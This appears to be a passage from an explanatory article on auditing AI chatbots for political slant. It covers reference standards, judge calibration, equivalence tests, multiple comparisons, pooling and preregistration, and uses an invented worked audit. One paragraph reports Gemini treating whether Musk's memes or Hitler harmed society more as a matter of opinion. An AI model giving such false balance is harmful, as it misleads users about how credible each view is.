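| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The Claude models ran with hidden instructions that include guidance on even-handedness. Grok and Llama ran with their own companies' instructions, and GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic notes that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so this may explain part of the five-point gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.

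*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) objects to companies grading their own models, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the results. However, when Claude graded models for even-handedness, it ranked two competitors above itself, and its verdicts matched GPT-5's 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Hall notes that Anthropic's report on the later Claude Opus 4.5 also covers even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals.

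Like OpenAI's bias score, the even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors, but the auditor can add this information by recording which side got the better answer. The score also depends on how strict the rubric is, as Anthropic points out. For example, a model that passes each of five independent checks 95% of the time passes all five only 77% of the time.

A model can also treat both sides equally on request and still lean strongly to one side by default. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a model that always mentions both sides' arguments but always picks the left-wing policy when asked to choose. Such a model could write equally good essays for either party and get full marks on a test of mirrored requests.

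Chen, Burakowski and colleagues ran another kind of symmetry test by keeping a motion's text fixed and changing the party named as its sponsor. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions with no party named, and 45 when the prompt attributes them to the far-right party Vox, the name lowers support by 15 percentage points. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less supportive when the named party was right-wing. But a sponsor's name can be a reasonable clue to what a vaguely worded motion would do, so some difference in support might be justified.

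### Comparison with other models

The average of other models is the easiest standard to compute, but it is also the hardest to defend as neutral because it hides any slant the models share. It works better for finding a model that differs from the rest. In the Swedish study, for example, Grok averaged +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

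Two proposals on gender also separate Grok's politics from the models' general tendency to argue for whatever the prompt proposes. Supporting a third legal gender is progressive, and supporting repeal of the Gender Recognition Act is conservative. The other five models averaged +0.83 on the third gender and +0.79 on repeal. Subtracting the third-gender score from the repeal score and halving the result gives −0.02, so their average position on the two is almost exactly balanced. Half the sum is 0.81, which suggests a strong tendency to argue for any proposal. For Grok, the same calculation gives a conservative position of 1.19 and a similar tendency of 0.73. The proposals aren't exact opposites. The study also highlights them because Grok stood out, so they exaggerate its overall distance from the other models.

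Grok's results show how much the standard matters outside invented examples:

| Standard | Source | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Other models, in Swedish | *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* | Further right on migration, crime and gender |
| Swedish parties | *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* | About equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates |
| American voters | Aldahoul and colleagues | Left of the average voter, though the Grok models were the most conservative on average |
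| American readers, late summer 2025 | Hall | The most left-slanted of the major models |
| Mirrored requests | Anthropic | Even-handed in 96% of pairs |

The studies used different versions of Grok and different questions, so the reference standard isn't the only reason their results disagree. But all five results could still be true of a single version.

### When the parties disagree about facts

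Some political disputes are partly factual, and there the evidence can serve as zero. Suppose an audit has 30 questions about values and 10 about facts that the parties dispute. The evidence supports the left-wing party on eight of the ten and the right-wing party on two. A model that is balanced on values and always right about the facts scores

$$\frac{30(0) + 8(-1) + 2(1)}{40} = -0.15$$

The model leans left relative to the midpoint between the parties but has no slant relative to the evidence. To score zero on the party standard without changing its answers about values, it would have to get three of the ten facts wrong. The federal purchasing memo calls for models that are both truthful and nonpartisan, and a developer can't deliver both here if "nonpartisan" means halfway between the parties.

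The LessWrong post argues that this explains part of the left lean in the Washington Post's test, and gives climate change, vaccines and tariffs as examples. The argument is sound for factual claims, such as whether people are warming the climate. It is weaker for policy, because agreement among climate scientists doesn't settle whether a carbon tax is worth its cost. Experts can also share political views that affect which policies they recommend. The auditor should therefore score factual and value questions separately and publish which questions are in each group, so readers can move any they think are misplaced.

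Rewarding balance everywhere causes the opposite problem. Hall recounts that in 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. A test that gave full marks for covering both sides would count that answer as a success. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that presenting opposing views as equals can mislead users about how credible each one is.

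### When the centre moves

A model's slant relative to the average voter can change while its answers stay the same. If the model in the opening example stays at −0.10 and the average voter moves from +0.10 to +0.20, the model's slant grows from −0.20 to −0.30. The new figure correctly describes the model's distance from today's voters, but the developer didn't cause the change. An auditor who wants to track the developer's changes should keep the standard fixed at one date and report the distance from current opinion separately.

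A zero point based on party positions can also move. *Large Means Left* assigns the five parties in the German parliament evenly spaced positions from −1 to +1, in the order in which they sit. The Greens sit in the middle, so their position is zero. Until 2025 the Free Democrats sat to their right, and with six evenly spaced parties the Greens would have been at −0.2. When the Free Democrats lost their seats, the Greens moved to the centre of the scale without changing their policies. The paper warns that its score can change while a model's preferences stay the same.

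The same scale puts the parliament that Germans elected well to the right of zero. The paper gives 37%, although its formula gives a smaller figure when applied to the seats the five parties won in February 2025:

$$\frac{-64 - 60 + 0 + 104 + 152}{629} \approx 0.21$$

The largest models averaged 22% to the left. An auditor who used the elected parliament as the zero point would therefore report a larger left lean than one who used the middle of the seating order.

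A political centre defined in one country may not be a suitable reference in another. American auditors would probably count support for a third legal gender as left-wing and expect the main centre-left party to favour it. In Sweden, that party, the Social Democrats, opposes it as strongly as the Moderates and the nationalist Sweden Democrats do. The Swedish researchers note that in a similar American study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that models look more centrist in Sweden because Swedish politics is further left. This is plausible, but their distance measure would also make balanced writing look centrist in any country.

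An auditor also cannot measure a model once in English and then subtract each country's centre, because the model's answers change with the language. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write about 30 American and 30 Chinese issues in English and Chinese. On Chinese issues, the share of wholly favourable texts rose from 11% in English to 30% in Chinese for DeepSeek-V3, and from 7% to 17% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Across all 60 issues, the prompt's language affected the models' stances slightly more than the developer's country did. An audit for Swedish users therefore needs Swedish prompts and a Swedish reference standard.

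### Whether "bias" is the wrong word

If every standard is a choice, perhaps nobody should speak of political bias at all. Fisher and colleagues argue that the spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are also a political position. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that auditors can't observe a developer's intentions or reliably predict the effects of an answer.

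The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports Rawls's view that the three can't all hold at once, and that neutral effects are impossible. For example, a model that helps both parties equally well with mirrored requests follows a neutral procedure, but its help will benefit one party more if that party's supporters use chatbots far more.

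These arguments rule out a model that is neutral in every sense, but measuring slant can still be useful. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Slant can be measured from a conventional zero, just as altitude is measured from sea level, though calling a model biased, unlike calling a place above sea level, implies a fault.

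One option is to report a model's political position without judging whether it is slanted. Aldahoul and colleagues do this when they place a model between groups of voters and call the result ideology. Readers can then work out the slant relative to the median voter or any other standard they prefer. But a government buyer deciding whether a model is neutral enough still needs a standard, and if none is stated, each official may apply a different one.

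The other reply is to state several standards and check whether the conclusion holds under all of them. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, takes a step in this direction by combining four measures. One compares models' language with that of Republican and Democratic legislators, and another classifies the politics of the models' policy recommendations. In the opening example, the three standards lie at +0.10, −0.10 and −0.35. A model that scored −0.60 would be left of all three, so the auditor could call it left-leaning without settling which standard is best. The model at −0.10 is left-leaning under the first standard, neutral under the second and right-leaning under the third, so the auditor should report that the result depends on the standard.

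Most American chatbots lean left when they are compared with surveyed voters or judged by readers from both parties. It isn't clear that most do when they are compared with members of Congress, because the models are spread across the gap between the parties. A test of mirrored requests can't confirm or refute a left lean unless it records which side each model favors.

An auditor can also abuse this method by adding a standard so far left that no model falls beyond it, which blocks any finding of left-wing slant. The auditor therefore has to choose the standards, and explain why each is relevant to the model's users, before seeing any scores.

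## Deciding whether a model leans: a worked audit

In an invented audit, an auditor asks a chatbot 100 political questions in 20 wordings each, and an AI judge scores the 2,000 answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Zero is the midpoint between the average Democratic voter, at −0.5, and the average Republican voter, at +0.5. The chatbot's average is −0.12, with a standard error of 0.0384, so the 95% interval runs from −0.195 to −0.045. If the chatbot were neutral, chance would produce an average this far from zero in about 2 of 1,000 such audits. Many auditors would stop here and report a left lean.

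This auditor also checks the judge. A panel with equal numbers from both parties rates a random 100 of the answers, and the judge turns out to place them 0.05 further left than the panel does. The gap between judge and panel has a standard deviation of 0.30 from answer to answer, so the offset has a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{100} = 0.03$. The corrected slant is

$$-0.12 - (-0.05) = -0.07, \qquad SE = \sqrt{0.0384^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.049$$

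The 95% interval now runs from about −0.17 to 0.03. It includes zero, so the auditor can no longer say that the chatbot leans left. The change comes mainly from the 0.05 shift. If the judge had shown no offset but the same uncertainty, the interval would have been −0.22 to −0.02, which would still indicate a left lean.

Correcting a judge's scores can also reveal a difference that its bias had hidden. In a simulated example from Arawjo, scores from a judge that favoured long answers showed no difference between two versions of a writing tool. After correction using 15 human ratings per version, the version with shorter answers was 1.43 points better on a 25-point scale (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

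The correction removes only the judge's part of the method effect. Any shift from the questionnaire itself is still in the −0.07.

### Testing for neutrality

Reporting that the chatbot has no slant would also be wrong, because the interval includes −0.17, which is a third of the way from the midpoint to the average Democrat. This mistake is common in other fields. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

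No audit can show that a slant is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The auditor first sets a margin, here 0.10, and then tests two hypotheses: that the slant is −0.10 or further left, and that it is +0.10 or further right. The chatbot counts as close to neutral only if the auditor can reject both. At the 5% level, each estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin:

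$$\frac{-0.07 + 0.10}{0.049} \approx 0.6, \qquad \frac{0.10 + 0.07}{0.049} \approx 3.5$$

The auditor can rule out a right slant of 0.10 or more, but not a left slant of that size. The auditor can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. Here it runs from −0.15 to 0.01, so the chatbot fails the test and the audit has shown neither slant nor neutrality.

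The table shows this result beside four other possible ones, all with a margin of 0.10:

| Slant | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.28 to −0.12 | −0.27 to −0.13 | Leans left by more than the margin |
| −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.20 to −0.04 | −0.19 to −0.05 | Leans left, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.09 to −0.01 | −0.08 to −0.02 | Leans left, but by too little to matter |
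| 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.07 | Close to neutral |
| −0.07 | 0.049 | −0.17 to 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.01 | Undetermined |

The margin matters a great deal, and political auditing has no standard one, so the auditor has to justify a figure before seeing the data, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) also argues. Drug regulators, by contrast, have a set standard and treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. One way to justify a margin is to compare it with a difference that everyone agrees is large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points. The invented auditor chose 0.10 because it is a tenth of the distance between the two parties' voters.

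When theory and practice offer no guide, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has a good chance of detecting. That seems a poor rule for political audits, because a smaller audit could then pass a larger slant as neutral.

The auditor can also report the narrowest margin that the chatbot would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. Here it is $0.07 + 1.645 \times 0.049 \approx 0.15$. Readers can use this bound to see which slants the data rule out, but it doesn't establish neutrality, because the margin was calculated from the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction, and treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any margin one could defend.

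### Which extra data would help

The auditor could have predicted an unclear result. With a standard error of 0.049, even a perfectly neutral chatbot would pass the equivalence test only 32% of the time. The table compares ways to raise that probability, using the same variance components as the original design.

| Change to the audit | Standard error | Chance that a neutral chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
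| None | 0.049 | 32% |
| 50 runs per prompt (98,000 extra calls) | 0.048 | 33% |
| 40 wordings (2,000 extra calls) | 0.046 | 41% |
| 200 questions (2,000 extra calls) | 0.043 | 49% |
| 400 human-rated answers in place of 100 | 0.041 | 56% |
| 40 wordings, 200 questions and 400 human-rated answers | 0.031 | 89% |

The best single step is to collect 300 more human ratings, because extra calls leave the calibration error at 0.03. If a clearer rubric halved the typical gap between judge and panel, the original 100 ratings would be as informative as 400 are now. Arawjo warns auditors to tune the judge on separate answers, because a judge tuned on the calibration answers will look more accurate than it is.

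If the estimate stayed at −0.07, the standard error would have to fall below 0.018 to show that the chatbot is close to neutral, and no number of calls would get it that low. Showing a left lean would only require a standard error below 0.036. The last design in the table would achieve this, with an interval from −0.13 to −0.01. The auditor would then know that the chatbot leans left, but not whether the lean exceeds the margin.

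### Thirty topics and their false alarms

The 100 questions cover 30 topics, and readers will want to know about each of them. If the chatbot has no slant on any topic, testing each one at the 5% level should still produce an average of $30 \times 0.05 = 1.5$ false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. A headline such as "chatbot biased on guns" could easily be based on a false alarm.

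The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so a topic needs a p-value below 0.0017 to count as slanted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used this correction when testing each model for bias on a set of concepts, typically 30 to 190. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real slants. If a topic's estimate has a standard error of 0.15, it has to be 0.47 from zero instead of 0.29.

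A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the topics flagged. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 2 × 0.05/30, and so on, then flags every topic up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the five smallest are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03 and the rest are larger than 0.05, this method flags four topics and Bonferroni flags one.

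Neither method protects against a shared method effect. Suppose the chatbot is neutral on every topic, but the auditor hasn't corrected the judge's offset of −0.05. The expected number of false alarms rises from 1.5 to only 1.9 if the standard error per topic is 0.15, but to 5.1 if it is 0.05, with nearly all of them pointing left. A larger audit would therefore produce more false alarms, and together they would look like a consistent political lean.

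### Pulling noisy estimates together

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that researchers should usually replace such corrections with a multilevel model. They doubt that real effects are ever exactly zero, and worry more about getting the direction or size wrong. Write $y_{mt}$ for the estimated slant of model $m$ on topic $t$, and $s_{mt}$ for its standard error. Then

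$$y_{mt} \sim N(\theta_{mt}, s_{mt}^2), \qquad \theta_{mt} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_t + \gamma_{mt}$$

The true slant $\theta_{mt}$ is the sum of the average over all models and topics ($\mu$), the model's overall departure from that average ($\alpha_m$), the departure that all models share on the topic ($\beta_t$), and the departure specific to this model on this topic ($\gamma_{mt}$). The last three each follow a normal distribution around zero, and the software estimates the width of each distribution.

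With a single model, the result is a weighted average of the topic's own estimate and the model's average over all topics, $\bar{\theta}$:

$$\hat{\theta}_t = \bar{\theta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s_t^2}\,(y_t - \bar{\theta})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true slants between topics. In the invented audit the average is −0.07, and let $\sigma$ be 0.10. The questions on guns give an estimate of −0.35. How far the model pulls this back depends on how many questions there were:

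| Questions on guns | Standard error | Weight on the guns estimate | Pooled slant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.31 | −0.16 | −0.32 to 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.29 | −0.38 to −0.21 |

Without pooling, both estimates would count as significant left slants. With only four questions, chance probably explains much of the distance from −0.07, so pooling moves the estimate more than halfway back to that value.

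Gelman and colleagues tested the multilevel model in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where true effects differed little and the estimates were noisy. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. The simulations drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes, so the model may do less well on real data. Like the corrections it replaces, the model can't remove an error that the estimates share.

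### When pooling hides a real outlier

Pooling works badly for a model that is unlike the others. Say nine chatbots have an average slant of −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. A tenth scores +0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, which on its own is good evidence of a right lean. The formula gives the tenth chatbot's own score a weight of only $0.05^2/(0.05^2 + 0.10^2) = 0.2$. Its pooled estimate is therefore $-0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = -0.10$, which makes a right-leaning chatbot appear to lean left.

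If the auditor instead estimates the spread from all ten chatbots, the outlier makes the estimated spread much wider. The tenth chatbot's estimate then keeps most of its lean, but the noisy estimates for the other nine barely move towards each other.

A distribution with heavier tails allows for occasional extreme values. For election forecasts, rafalab recommends one such distribution, the t-distribution with few degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.05, the tenth chatbot's pooled estimate is about +0.20. The auditor can also include a known characteristic of the chatbots in the statistical model, such as their developer, so that each chatbot's estimate moves towards those of similar chatbots. Whatever the method, publishing the raw estimates beside the pooled ones lets readers see which estimates moved most.

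Topics can be outliers too. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models argue for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. An AI judge rated 85.5% of the pairs even-handed overall, but only 60% to 75% on gender, immigration and climate change. If those three topics averaged 67.5%, the other eleven averaged about 90%. Pulling a model's immigration result towards its average over all topics would hide much of the problem.

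All 11 models were uneven in the same direction on these topics, so the term $\beta_t$ would capture the pattern if the auditor analysed the models together. A shared pattern could also come from the judge. Two other judges gave different estimates of how common the problem was, but identified the same topics and direction.

### Choosing prompts after seeing the results

The averages for the invented audit's 20 wordings have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the lowest and highest will typically each be about 0.20 from the overall average. An auditor who published only the result from the most left-leaning wording would report a slant of about −0.27 after the judge correction, while one who chose the most right-leaning wording would report about +0.13. Both results would be statistically significant by the usual formula.

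Dropping topics works the same way. Leaving out the five most right-leaning of the 30 topics would typically move the average about 0.05 to the left, enough to cancel the judge correction. The auditor may do this in good faith, for example by deciding that a wording must have been unclear because it gave an odd result. Messing cites a study of AI-labelled data in which choosing the model and prompt strategically could reverse the sign of 68% of significant effects.

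Stopping an audit early because of its result is another form of selection. An auditor who tests for slant after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly report slant in about 19% of audits of a neutral model. It is safer to stop when the interval is narrow enough, wherever it lies. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) used such a rule in nine test evaluations. The rule cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

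Advance registration means publishing a dated plan before collecting results. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends that the plan fix the prompt variants, the model version and settings, the analysis, the limits of the intended claim, and which tests share an error rate. For a political audit, the plan should also fix the reference standard, the neutrality margin, and the treatment of refusals. The auditor can run a pilot first, provided they exclude its answers from the final estimate.

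Ordinary registration is a weak safeguard when the model is already available, because an auditor can try many prompts in private and then register the best one. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 prompt setups on 20 models in two tasks where the true effect was zero. When a setup produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in one task and 32 of 44 in the other.

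Chance explains much of the second result. That task asked which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and a model showed a false effect if it chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. Choosing at random would reach that threshold 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of all valid combinations of model and setup reached it, compared with 27% of those whose setup had reached it on the previous model. The protocol clearly filters out lucky results, but this task provides little evidence about whether it would stop a prompt that reliably pushes every model one way.

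An auditor studying one particular chatbot can't replace it with a later model, but can develop the questions on older versions and register them before the next release. If the chatbot has already been released, the auditor can register a plan that specifies a large pool of untried questions and wordings, then draw the sample at random from that pool.

Registration also makes failed predictions visible, though it doesn't remove a method effect. Amayuelas and colleagues decided in advance which topics were value-laden and which were technical, and expected language to matter more for the value-laden ones. They reported that their data didn't support this. They also disclosed that they dropped two topics because the prompts didn't define two opposing sides.

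### What a reader needs to check the claim

Published evaluations often omit the necessary figures. In an audit of 628 AI papers, Anand found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once, and only 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty. For a claim about political slant, a reader needs at least these:

| What to publish | In the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Reference standard | Midpoint between average Democratic and Republican voters |
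| Model and judge | Exact versions, settings and prompts |
| Size of the design | 100 questions, 20 wordings, 1 judge, 1 run |
| Variance components | Questions 0.09, wordings 0.01, question × wording 0.05, runs 0.10 |
| Raw average | −0.12, standard error 0.038 |
| Judge offset | −0.05, standard error 0.03, from 100 random answers |
| Human raters | Number from each party, and how far they agreed |
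| Corrected slant | −0.07, standard error 0.049 |
| Intervals | 95%: −0.17 to 0.03; 90%: −0.15 to 0.01 |
| Neutrality margin | 0.10, with the reason and the date it was set |
| Topics tested | All 30, with raw and pooled estimates |
| Refusals | Number on each topic, and how they were scored |
| Registered plan | Date, and every later change |

Readers can apply their own standards to these figures. Someone who thinks a slant matters only if it reaches 0.20 can conclude that the chatbot is close enough to neutral, because the 90% interval lies inside that margin. The audit was far too small to settle the question for someone who would accept no more than 0.05.
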